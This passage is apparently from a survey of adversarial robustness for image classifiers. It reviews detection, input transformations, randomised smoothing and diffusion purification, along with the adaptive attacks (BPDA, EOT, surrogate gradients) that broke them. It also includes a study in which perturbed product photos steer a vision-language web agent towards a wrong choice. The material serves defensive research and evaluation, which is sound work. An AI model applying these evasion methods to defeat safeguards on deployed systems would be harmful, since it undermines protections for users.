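In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) turned the converse into a fast defence. It uses ten steps of PGD to look for a nearby point with a different label, and rejects the input if it finds one. The search radius on CIFAR-10 is only 0.0055, or about 1.4/255, because a larger one would reject too many clean images. They attacked the defence with several adaptive methods, including BPDA through the PGD check. At 8/255, robust accuracy with detection was 57.1%, compared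 with 50.0% for the best alternative in their tests.

They also object that the usual definition is too lenient about rejections, because a detector can reject an image after the slightest change and still count as robust on it. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.4, one published detector had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection, yet changes of at most 0.02 could make it reject 99.3% of test images. Such changes would be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop a system from working.

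Chen and colleagues therefore extended the converse to count rejecting a slightly changed image as an error. If every image lies at least 6/255 from the classifier's boundary, a system that rejects inputs within 2/255 of the boundary correctly labels every image changed by up to 4/255, and either correctly labels or rejects every image changed by up to 8/255. Their bound is tight, so for some data no system can do better.

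*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines rejection with transduction, which means training on the unlabelled test inputs, possibly already attacked, before classifying them. After retraining the network, the defence rejects any input that lies close to its decision boundary. In CIFAR-10 tests at 8/255, a small network reached 73.9% robust accuracy with both techniques, 63.4% with rejection alone and 44.8% with plain adversarial training, each measured against the strongest attack tried.

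Palumbo and colleagues applied Tramèr's test to their own result and noted that the result stays below 79%, which they call a theoretical upper bound. That figure is only the best accuracy known at the time, so a better classifier would raise it. Tramèr's theorem covers detectors that are fixed before the attack, so the comparison is only a rough guide for a system that retrains on each batch.

### Attackers with limited computing power

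The theorem requires that no wrongly labelled, accepted point exists within ε of the image. Even if such points exist, a detector might be secure because nobody can find them in a reasonable time. The reduction fails for such a detector because the reduction's unlimited search might return one of those points.

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, built a learning task where this happens. Each input carries a digital signature, a short code that only the holder of a private key can produce, along with a public key that anyone can use to check it. The detector rejects inputs whose signature doesn't match. An attacker who alters the content needs a new signature and can't forge one in practical time. The attacker can't swap in a different public key either, because the key is stored in an error-correcting code that takes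 more changes to overwrite than the attacker is allowed. With unlimited computing power, the attacker could try every possible signature.

This proves that the objection is sound in principle, but photographs don't come with signatures, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar is possible for image classification. They also built a task in which the system must always give a label and again resists only attackers with limited computing power, so limits on the attacker can help classifiers as well as detectors.

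*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) compares the difficulty of attacking and defending networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Finding an adversarial example is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Training a network to be robust belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder still. A defence that runs when the input arrives is NP-hard to compute, but attacking it is harder still. These are worst-case results, and PGD usually breaks an ordinary network with little computation.

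Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, studied attackers and defenders who both have limited resources. They proved that a classification task can be defended by detection exactly when it can be defended by mitigation, which means answering correctly despite the attack. This is similar to Tramèr's result, but it applies to more realistic parties and uses different definitions.

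*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), the later version of the paper, explains the difference. The attacker may submit any inputs, and detection means flagging the attacker's batch at a noticeably different rate from a natural batch, so Tramèr's reduction does not apply. The paper proves that every learnable classification task has either a defence that beats all much weaker attackers or a single attack that fools all much weaker defenders, where "much weaker" means having less than roughly the square root of the other side's computing resources.

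The implication does not hold for generative tasks, where one input has many correct answers. The classification proof treats disagreement between two systems as a sign of error, which only works if there is a single right answer. Under standard cryptographic assumptions and some stronger ones, Gluch and colleagues constructed a generative task in which an attacker can defeat every fixed model of limited size, but a defender who does further computation after seeing the input still answers correctly.

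## Transforming or mutating the input before classification

A defence can slightly change every input before classifying it, rather than judge whether the input is unusual. The methods in this section use a fixed or random rule, such as rounding the colours or adding noise, and need no learned model of natural images. They assume that adversarial perturbations are fragile. An attack tunes thousands of tiny pixel changes to one network and one exact image, so disturbing the pixels should make the attack less effective, whereas a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after mild blurring.

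But how fragile a perturbation is depends on how the attacker built it. An attacker who includes the transformation in the search looks for perturbations that survive it, and the assumption does not rule these out.

### Rounding and smoothing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, tested two kinds of fixed rule. Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, reduction to i bits turns a value v into

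round(v · (2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1).

Rounding to 4 bits turns every value from 94 to 110 on the 0–255 scale into 102. If the clean value is 102, this removes any change of up to 8, but if it is 107, adding 4 gives 111, which rounds to 119.

Smoothing makes nearby or similar parts of an image more alike. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated extreme pixels. Non-local means smoothing averages similar patches across a larger area.

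These rules appeared to work well against attacks on the undefended CIFAR-10 network. Rounding to 4 bits raised accuracy from 0% to 84% under one of Carlini and Wagner's l2 attacks, and lowered clean accuracy only from 94.84% to 93.11%. But Xu and colleagues advise against using rounding alone. An attacker can set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, so that the image looks solid grey to a person but one-bit rounding turns it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses.

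They built a detector instead:

1. Classify the original image.
2. Squeeze it in several ways and classify each result.
3. For each squeezed version, add up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and the original's, and keep the largest total.
4. Reject the image if this total, which lies between 0 and 2, exceeds a threshold that at most 5% of clean training images exceed.

Suppose the network gives "dog" 0.9 and "cat" 0.1 on the original image, and 0.2 and 0.8 after smoothing. Each score changes by 0.7, for a total of 1.4. This exceeds the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14, so the detector rejects the image. A clean image whose scores move from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.8 and 0.2 has a total change of 0.3 and passes.

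The CIFAR-10 detector caught 84.5% of successful adversarial examples from eleven attack settings, at a false-positive rate of 4.9%. It caught at least 98% of examples from the six settings based on Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which search for very small changes, but only 21% of those from FGSM and 55% from an early form of PGD. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

Other researchers then added the detector's score to the attack objective and reported 100% success against an earlier version. Xu and colleagues ran that attack on their handwritten-digit detector, which had a much stricter threshold. With no limit on the size of the change, the attack succeeded on 68% of images. When they clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, success fell to 1%. This result is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack had searched without the limit and its largest pixel change averaged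 0.79. A search that respected the limit from the start might have found other adversarial examples.

They also tried randomising the rounding cutoff, which lowered unrestricted success from 68% to 17%. An attack on just three cutoffs at once raised it again to about 47%.

### JPEG compression

JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. A small perturbation can disappear in the rounding. Users set the quality from 1 to 100, and lower settings round more coarsely.

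*Shield (2018)* proposed JPEG compression as a fast defence but recommended using it only alongside other techniques. This caution was justified, because Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce even the strongest of a group of ImageNet defences, which included JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, to 0% accuracy.

An attacker doesn't need to know the exact JPEG quality setting. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, with changes of at most 8/255. When inputs were compressed with JPEG at quality 20, accuracy was 70.6% against a set of attacks that included one built to survive qualities from 60 to 95. Adding an attack built for qualities from 10 to 95 lowered accuracy to 58.5%. Both attacks were built without knowledge of the defence.

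### Random resizing and the Barrage of Random Transforms

Randomising the transformation prevents the attacker from knowing which one the next input will undergo, but the attacker can still optimise over many random draws. Xie and colleagues (2018) enlarged each 299-pixel-wide ImageNet image to a random width of up to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel-wide frame, filling the rest with zeros. This gives 12,528 possible layouts. The defence ranked second in a 2017 competition, but the strongest attack its designers tested used a small fixed set of layouts. Athalye and colleagues used EOT, drawing fresh layouts at every step, and reduced accuracy to 0% with perturbations of at most 0.031, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten.

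The Barrage of Random Transforms (Raff and colleagues, 2019) uses far more randomness. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes the defence as applying several randomly chosen transformations to each input, in random order and with random settings. The pool includes JPEG compression, swirling, noise, zooming, colour changes and denoising. Raff and colleagues reported robust accuracy on ImageNet 24 times that of adversarial training. Their attack used EOT and BPDA, so the evaluation looked adaptive.

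Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that the BPDA step was the weak part of Raff and colleagues' attack. Raff and colleagues had trained a small network to imitate each transformation and computed gradients through the imitations. The original code was not public, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence. They attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with 40 PGD steps and a budget of 16/255. The table gives the defence's accuracy.

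| Gradient used by the attack | All transformations | Only transformations with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation networks for most transformations, the identity for a few | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| The identity for every transformation | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradient wherever one exists | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The imitation networks did worse than treating the transformations as if they changed nothing. Each of their output pixels depends only on input pixels less than 11 pixels away, so they cannot reproduce a crop that moves pixels much further across a 224-pixel image. The designers had also trained them on unaltered images, but in the attack they receive images that earlier transformations have already changed. Because the attack multiplies the gradients of successive transformations, one bad gradient can ruin the result.

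Sitawarin and colleagues also built the strongest defence of this kind that they could, in case Raff and colleagues had chosen poor settings. They used 33 types of transformation, all with usable gradients, and tuned the strengths and frequencies with an automated search. An ordinary EOT attack left the tuned defence with 70.8% accuracy on Imagenette, and AutoAttack combined with EOT left it with 85.5%, close to its clean accuracy of 89.0%. Sitawarin and colleagues' own attack, which used a different loss and an optimiser better suited to noisy gradients, reduced accuracy to 6.3%.

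On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gap between the EOT attack and theirs was much smaller (33.8% against 29.9%), but the defence was weak under both. Training the defence on examples from their attack helped on CIFAR-10, though it still fell short of ordinary adversarial training.

### A network that ignores the randomness

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that random transformations protect a network less as it learns to cope with their randomness. Choosing better transformations does not remove this problem.

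To see why, consider the extreme case in which training has made the network F perfectly invariant to the random transformations, so that F(t(x)) = F(x) for every input x and every transformation t. This also holds for adversarial examples, so if x′ fools F without the transformation, F(t(x′)) is the same wrong answer for every t, and the attacker can ignore the defence.

Designers still want the network to be invariant to these transformations, because random resizing or colour changes lower its accuracy on clean images. Training on transformed images restores that accuracy but removes the protection. Without this training, the network may resist some attacks, partly because it reacts unpredictably to its own preprocessing.

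Gao and colleagues also found that many random defences have too little randomness to stop plain PGD, even without EOT. PGD takes many small steps, each with a new random draw, so the steps average out much of the randomness. When a defence withstands an attack with few steps, the low number of steps may therefore explain the result more than the defence does.

### Counting label changes under mutation

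Detection can also rely on the fragility assumption. If random disturbance changes an adversarial example's label more often than a clean image's, a detector can disturb an input many times and count the label changes. *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (2018) disturbed the input.

In a later paper from the same group, *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) altered the network instead of the input. They made hundreds of slightly changed copies of a classifier, called mutants, for example by reversing the sign of a few neurons' weights. They kept only mutants with at least 90% of the original's accuracy. An input's label-change rate is the share of mutants that label it differently from the original network.

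With 0.5% of neurons reversed in a CIFAR-10 network, clean images had an average rate of 5%, FGSM examples 28% and examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack 34%. Unaltered images that the network misclassified had a rate of 32%, so the detector also flags ordinary mistakes.

Running 500 mutants on every input would be slow, so Wang and colleagues use a sequential test that stops once the evidence is strong enough. Let h be the threshold rate and d a small margin around it. After n mutants, of which z changed the label, the test computes

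L = [p₁ᶻ (1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᶻ] / [p₀ᶻ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᶻ], with p₁ = h − d and p₀ = h + d.

L is the likelihood of the results so far under a low label-change rate, divided by their likelihood under a high one. With both error limits set to 5%, the test classifies the input as an attack when L falls to 0.05/0.95 = 0.053 and as clean when L reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19. Otherwise it runs another mutant.

For the CIFAR-10 network above, h is about 0.06 and d about 0.006, so p₁ = 0.054 and p₀ = 0.066. Each mutant that changes the label multiplies L by 0.82, and each that agrees multiplies it by 1.013. An input whose label changes every time triggers an alarm after 15 mutants, but one whose label never changes needs 231 to pass. Clean inputs therefore take longer to test than adversarial ones, which is a drawback because most inputs are clean.

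The neuron-reversing version detected 90.6% of attacks on CIFAR-10, using 86 mutants on average, but also rejected 26% of clean images. The 5% error limits apply only to deciding whether an input's label-change rate is above the threshold, so they do not limit how often clean images have a high rate.

Wang and colleagues tested no attack designed to evade the detector. They suggest that it works because attacks try to make small changes, which leaves adversarial examples so close to the decision boundary that a slight shift in the boundary changes their label. If so, an attack might evade the detector by moving examples further from the boundary, as PGD may do, since it continues until the network is confident in the wrong label.

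### Testing class scores under noise

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) found that, on one CIFAR-10 network, PGD examples were farther from the nearest decision boundary than natural images were, at an average distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. Adding noise to these examples rarely flipped their labels back, but it did push their class scores towards the true class.

Their test uses that shift by measuring the predicted class's lead over each other class in the network's raw scores, adding random noise to the image many times, and averaging how much each lead shrinks. It compares the shrinkage with what is normal for clean images of the predicted class and rejects the input if any lead shrinks too much. The class that gains most also serves as a guess at the true label.

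Suppose a clean picture of a dog scores 10 for "dog" and 6 for "cat", and adding noise reduces this lead of 4 to 3.7. An attacked picture of a cat might score 20 for "dog" and 8 for "cat", and noise might reduce this lead of 12 to 2. The drop of 10, compared with a normal drop of 0.3, reveals the attack.

Roth and colleagues' test detected 99.1% of adversarial examples on a CIFAR-10 network attacked with PGD at 8/255, and rejected 0.2% of clean images. When they ran an attack that averaged its gradient over 100 noisy copies of the input, detection fell to 71.4% and the test rejected 4.5% of clean images. They concluded that the defence held up well.

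Tramèr and colleagues then examined the shrinkage that the test measures, which is the lead without noise minus the lead with noise. PGD makes the lead without noise unusually large, while attacks that look for the smallest change produce a lead that noise reverses. Averaging the gradient over noise stops the lead from reversing but leaves it unusually large.

Their attack therefore made each adversarial example's class scores match those of a real image from another class. This alone reduced the detection rate to 17%, and to 10% for a version of the test that used ten kinds of noise. When they also used EOT to match the scores under noise, the test detected none of the examples and the classifier misclassified all of them.

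Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently found a very similar attack. They made the scores of their adversarial examples match the average scores of a class, both with and without noise. The test caught at most 2.2% of these examples, at a threshold that rejected 5% of clean images.

They then tried to repair the detector by training a small network on the new examples. It caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% once the attack targeted that network. After repeated training against new adaptive attacks, the detector still caught only 2.9%. An adaptive attacker seems able to remove any sign of an attack from the class scores under noise, at least for a classifier without adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues note that matching scores is harder on adversarially trained networks, and they leave open how well the test would work on them.

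### Randomised smoothing

Noise can also support a proof, if the defence uses it differently. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a new classifier g by majority vote:

g(x) = the class that f(x + η) returns most often, where η is Gaussian noise.

The noise adds an independent random amount to every input number, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that f returns the winning class. If p is above one half, then g gives the same answer for every input within l2 distance

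R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. If σ = 0.25 and f answers "cat" on 90% of noisy copies, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is 0.32. No perturbation shorter than 0.32 can change the vote, whatever the attacker knows and however much computing power they have.

The proof treats f as a black box. An attacker who adds δ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Nothing is known about f except that it answers "cat" on 90% of the original cloud, so the proof assumes the worst arrangement of the other 10%. This puts every wrong answer at the far end of the cloud in the direction of δ, where the shift makes wrong answers more common as fast as possible. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that no other arrangement is worse. In that case the share of "cat" after the shift is

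Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

| Length of the perturbation | Lowest possible share of "cat" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 68% |
| 0.3 | 53% |
| 0.32 | 50% |

The radius grows as the runner-up class becomes less likely. If the runner-up has probability q, the radius is (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which gives 0.37 when q is 5%.

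This seems to conflict with the finding of Gao and colleagues, since designers train f on noisy images to make it insensitive to the noise. However, random resizing varies only a few settings, so a network can be insensitive to all of them and still misclassify an image after a pixel change that resizing never produces. Gaussian noise varies every pixel independently, so a network that is mostly insensitive to it gives few wrong answers anywhere around the image, including in the attacker's direction.

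### Costs and limits of the certificate

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the defender runs f on many noisy copies of the input, counts the votes and uses a lower bound on p that holds with high confidence, such as 99.9%. If 900 of 1,000 copies give "cat", the bound is about 0.87, and the certified radius is 0.28 instead of the 0.32 that p = 0.9 would give. If the bound is not above one half, the system abstains.

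The certified radius grows slowly with the number of noisy copies. Even if the classifier gives every copy the same label, the radius at σ = 0.25 is at most 0.62 with 1,000 copies and 0.95 with 100,000, the number Cohen and colleagues used per image.

A larger σ raises the radius only if f can still recognise the noisier images. With σ = 0.5 and p still at 0.9, the radius would double to 0.64. If the extra noise lowers p to 0.75, the radius is 0.34, barely above the original 0.32, and clean accuracy has probably fallen.

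The guarantee covers l2 distance, which makes it weak against changes spread over all pixels. On a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.32 covers only l-infinity changes up to about 1.5/255. On an ImageNet image, the same radius covers about 0.2/255, less than one colour step. A certificate also shows only that the label stays constant, and that label may be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that g labels correctly with a radius at least a stated size. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

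A later improvement came from changing f. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, and training one on noise costs accuracy. Salman and colleagues (2020) instead put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser, since these models learn to remove exactly this kind of noise. Their scheme works as follows:

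1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the stage of the diffusion model's training at which images had the same ratio of noise to content, and rescale the noisy image to match.
3. Run the denoiser once and classify the result.
4. Repeat with fresh noise, take the majority vote and compute the radius as before.

Here f is the denoiser followed by the classifier. The proof holds for any f, so it does not assume that the denoiser removes adversarial changes. A bad denoiser would lower p and shrink the radius, but the certificate would still be valid. With pretrained networks and no further training, the method certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best. Certification takes more compute because each noisy copy must also be run through the diffusion model, and the guarantee still covers only l2 changes.

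### Screenshots for web agents

Web agents, programs that read a page as an image and act on it, face much larger changes than these certificates cover. Lin and colleagues built an agent on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and asked it to pick a named product from shop pages with five product cards. The attacker altered the photo on one wrong card by up to 64/255 per colour value, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable. If every colour value in a 176-by-176 photo changes by the full 64/255, the change has an l2 length of about 77, more than 150 times the radius of 0.5.

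Before the agent read the page, the defence either compressed it with JPEG at quality 60 or added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 16/255. Each reduced accuracy on clean pages by about three points. The researchers compared an attacker who knew the agent's model but not the defence with one who optimised through the defence on the same page. The second attacker used BPDA for JPEG and two new noise samples per step for the Gaussian noise.

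| Defence | Accuracy, attacker unaware of the defence | Accuracy, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise, 16/255 | 39.6% | 12.1% |

The test used only 60 pages, so the uncertainty ranges under the adaptive attack are wide, at about 2% to 17% for JPEG and 5% to 20% for noise. The drop is still far larger than the uncertainty. Picking a card at random would be right 20% of the time, and the adaptive attacker pushed the agent below that by steering it towards one particular wrong product.

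## Rebuilding the input with a generative model

A defence can also use a learned model of natural images to build a new image that resembles the input and fits the model, then classify that image instead of a rounded or blurred copy of the input. If adversarial perturbations push images off the data manifold, the new image should lie back on it, without the perturbation.

### Autoencoders, pixel models and GANs

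MagNet, which Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen published in 2017, uses autoencoders trained only on clean images. Its detector rejects any input that differs too much from the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Its reformer then replaces every accepted input with a reconstruction, to remove perturbations too small to detect. Meng and Chen accepted that an attacker who knew the autoencoder's weights could defeat the defence, so MagNet picks its autoencoders at random from a larger collection. In the same year, Carlini and Wagner defeated this randomisation by training their own autoencoders and building adversarial examples that got past them. These examples transferred to MagNet with only slightly larger perturbations.

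PixelDefend, whose likelihood test appeared earlier as a detector, also works as a purifier. It looks for the most probable image close to the input:

maximise p(x*) subject to ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε_defend,

where p is the likelihood under the PixelCNN. An exact search would take far too long, so PixelDefend goes through the colour values one at a time. For each, it picks the most probable value within the limit, given the values it has already chosen. If a red value is 120 and the limit is 16, the candidates run from 104 to 136. This search has no useful gradient, so the attack that broke PixelDefend relied on BPDA.

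Defense-GAN (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its generator G turns a list of random numbers z, called a code, into an image. For an input x, the defence looks for the code whose image is nearest,

z* = argmin over z of ‖G(z) − x‖²,

by gradient descent from several random starting codes. It then classifies G(z*) instead of x. Whatever the attacker does to the input, the classifier only ever sees images that the generator can produce.

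Replacing an input with the closest image the generator can produce is no protection if the generator can produce adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues used a change of variable to find generated digits that were close to a clean digit but fooled the classifier. A perfect search would return such a digit unchanged, but Defense-GAN's search often moved to a different image, so this attack did not work on the real system. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of the digits. Defense-GAN was therefore weakened but not fully broken, and part of its resistance came from a flaw in its search. It was also hard to extend to photographs, because GANs of the time reproduced CIFAR-10 images poorly.

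### How DiffPure works

Diffusion models are much better generators. Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used them for a defence called DiffPure. A diffusion model learns to undo a process that adds a little Gaussian noise to an image at each of, typically, 1,000 steps, until nothing but noise is left. DiffPure runs only the first part of this process and then reverses it:

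1. Choose a stopping time t, such as step 100 of 1,000 for CIFAR-10.
2. Add all the noise up to time t in one go.
3. Let the diffusion model remove the noise step by step, back to time 0.
4. Classify the result.

The forward equation for step 2 is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every colour value, and ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. In step 3, the network estimates the noise in the current image. The defence subtracts a small part of that estimate, usually adds a little new noise, and repeats.

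With the common noise schedule, ᾱ is about 0.90 at step 100. The image is then multiplied by 0.95 and the noise by 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale colour values from −1 to 1, so on a scale from 0 to 255 this noise has a standard deviation of about 43. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each value by at most 8, which seems negligible by comparison.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images steadily closer together. The theorem does not give the distance between them at step 100, and a rough calculation suggests that they are still far apart. A typical PGD perturbation at 8/255 has an l2 length of about 1.08. At step 100, the noisy versions of a clean image and its attacked copy still differ by about six standard deviations of the noise, measured along the perturbation. The difference is this large because small changes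 to thousands of values add up, as they did for the linear classifier. The denoiser may therefore still detect a perturbation that the noise hides from a person.

A later stopping time adds more noise, which hides more of both the perturbation and the image. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, varied the stopping time from 30 to 300 steps, which raised the variance of the added noise from 0.012 to 0.606. Clean accuracy fell throughout, while robust accuracy rose at first. With too much noise, the denoiser may turn an image of a cat into a plausible image of a dog. It is also unclear what data to tune the stopping time on, because the diffusion model is trained without adversarial examples.

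### From 71% to 46%

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure reached 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. This was higher than many adversarially trained networks achieved at the time, and DiffPure does not require retraining the classifier. Researchers have since mostly examined whether the attack used to measure that accuracy was strong enough.

Memory was the obstacle to computing the gradient, because backpropagation through 100 runs of a large network has to keep the intermediate values of every run. Nie and colleagues avoided storing these values by using the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation backwards in time. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

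Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with what they call a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove a given amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones, with similar results, so they computed gradients through a version with few steps and used them to attack the full process. Under PGD with EOT, accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. AutoAttack left accuracy at 63.60%, so it was much weaker against this randomised defence than PGD with EOT and surrogate gradients.

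Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, dealt with the memory problem by using gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate values and recomputes the rest as needed. This gives the full gradient but requires more computation. They ran 200 PGD steps with 20 random draws per step and compared the result with earlier figures, including one from Huanran Chen and colleagues (2023), who had tested DiffPure alongside their own diffusion-based classifier.

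| Evaluation | Attack | DiffPure's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 71.29% |
| Huanran Chen and colleagues | Separate test, for comparison with their own defence | 53.52% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT and surrogate gradients | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD with EOT, full gradients, 200 steps, 20 draws | 45.83% |

Doubling the draws gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, so this attack had probably converged. The smaller differences in the table mean little, because Lee and Kim's 51.13% is for a larger classifier than their 46.84%, and with 512 test images the margin of error is about four points either way. The large drop came from replacing the adjoint method.

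Other purifiers lost more accuracy. GDMP, a guided version of DiffPure, pulls the image back towards the input while removing the noise. Its accuracy was 75.59% under BPDA but 24.06% under Lee and Kim's attack. The accuracy of DISCO, which rebuilds images with a different kind of network, fell from 47.18% to 0%. BPDA, which had seemed the strongest available attack on such defences, usually replaces the purifier with the identity function when computing gradients. This is a poor approximation for diffusion purifiers because they change the image a lot.

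### An attacker who knows the random numbers

DiffPure draws new random noise for every input, so some of the remaining 46% might come from the attacker not knowing that noise rather than from any cleaning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, tested this by giving the attacker the random numbers the defence would use. With those numbers fixed, the purifier is a deterministic network, so PGD applies directly.

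One study compared two versions of the purifier. DDPM sampling adds noise in both the forward process and denoising, whereas DDIM sampling adds it only in the forward process. When the attacker knew the forward noise, the DDIM version lost almost all its robustness, but the DDPM version kept much of it. The DDPM version lost its robustness only when the attacker also knew the denoising noise. This counts against the usual explanation that the forward noise washes out the perturbation, because knowing that noise should not then have mattered so much.

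*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) reports that accuracy fell to 16.8% in experiments by Liu and colleagues. Liu and Wei's own test with fixed randomness gave 23.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.9% under plain PGD with fresh randomness. On ImageNet at 4/255, the accuracy of a guided diffusion purifier fell from 63.7% to 29.5% under BPDA.

These figures are for an unusual attacker, one who knows the random numbers the defence will use. Liu and colleagues point out that this is realistic if someone learns the seed of the random number generator, but a defender may legitimately keep fresh random numbers secret. The fixed-randomness figure is best read as a measure of how much protection would remain without that secret. It is a pessimistic estimate of accuracy against an attacker who must choose an image before the defence draws its noise.

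### Which failures count

With a randomised defence, the same adversarial example may fail on one run and succeed on the next. Evaluations score these defences in three ways. The first purifies the final adversarial image once and checks the label. The second purifies it several times and counts the attack as successful if any run gives a wrong label. The third takes a majority vote over several runs.

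The table shows how much the choice matters for one attacked image purified ten times independently, if the vote needs at least six correct labels.

| Chance that one purification fails | Correct on a single run | Correct on all ten runs | Correct by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 97% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 17% |

The worst-of-several rule comes from DiffHammer (2024), an attack designed for diffusion purifiers. The rule assumes that an attacker can resubmit an image about ten times before the system blocks them, as with failed logins. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue in *DiffBreak* that a spam or phishing filter often has no memory of earlier attempts, so the attacker can try as often as they like, and any random defence with a real chance of failure will eventually fail. They call the single-run test statistically invalid.

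Averaging one run per image over many images estimates the attacker's chance of success per attempt. This is the right number for a one-off attempt, but it is of little use for judging an attacker who can retry.

Kassis and colleagues also found faults in the attack code used in earlier studies. Some programs averaged over too few random draws. One widely used library rounded the time steps, so a program that did not allow for this could run the denoiser at slightly different times in the forward and backward passes. For guided purifiers, most programs left out the gradient through the guidance, because it requires second derivatives that standard software switches off by default. The toolkit from Kassis and colleagues corrects these errors. Under the single-run rule, it lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05% with ten attack steps, close to the accuracy Li and colleagues had found with 200.

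Under the other two rules, they ran AutoAttack for up to 100 steps against the larger classifier, using 256 CIFAR-10 images and a perturbation limit of 8/255. They also rebuilt two attacks designed for diffusion purifiers. DiffAttack (2023) adds a loss at each denoising step to make the intermediate images deviate from their usual path. DiffHammer assumes that only some random paths through the purifier are vulnerable and concentrates on those.

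| Attack | DiffPure, worst of ten | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, worst of ten | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| Plain attack, corrected gradients | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| DiffAttack, corrected gradients | 15.63% | 39.45% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| DiffHammer, corrected gradients | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

The scoring rule alone does not explain the 17.19%, since DiffHammer reported 36.91% under the same rule with a plain full-gradient attack. But the rule is harsher than it sounds. The attack checks ten purifications at each step and stops at the first failure, so an image can face up to 1,000 purifications. Over that many, an image that fails on only 1% of runs would almost certainly fail at least once. An attacker who had to finish the image before getting ten tries would probably succeed less often.

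Kassis and colleagues conclude that the tailored attacks are no better than the plain one and sometimes worse. The majority column supports this for DiffHammer on GDMP, and on ImageNet DiffAttack was also nine points weaker against one classifier. They dismiss DiffHammer's seven-point lead in the first column as random variation, but chance would not usually produce a gap that large with 256 images. DiffHammer is also designed to cause a single failing run, which is what that column measures.

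They explain the results with a theorem. The denoiser is a neural network, so an attacker who follows the gradient through the purifier can make the denoiser produce misleading images. The theorem shows the direction of this effect but not its size, so the argument depends on the experiments.

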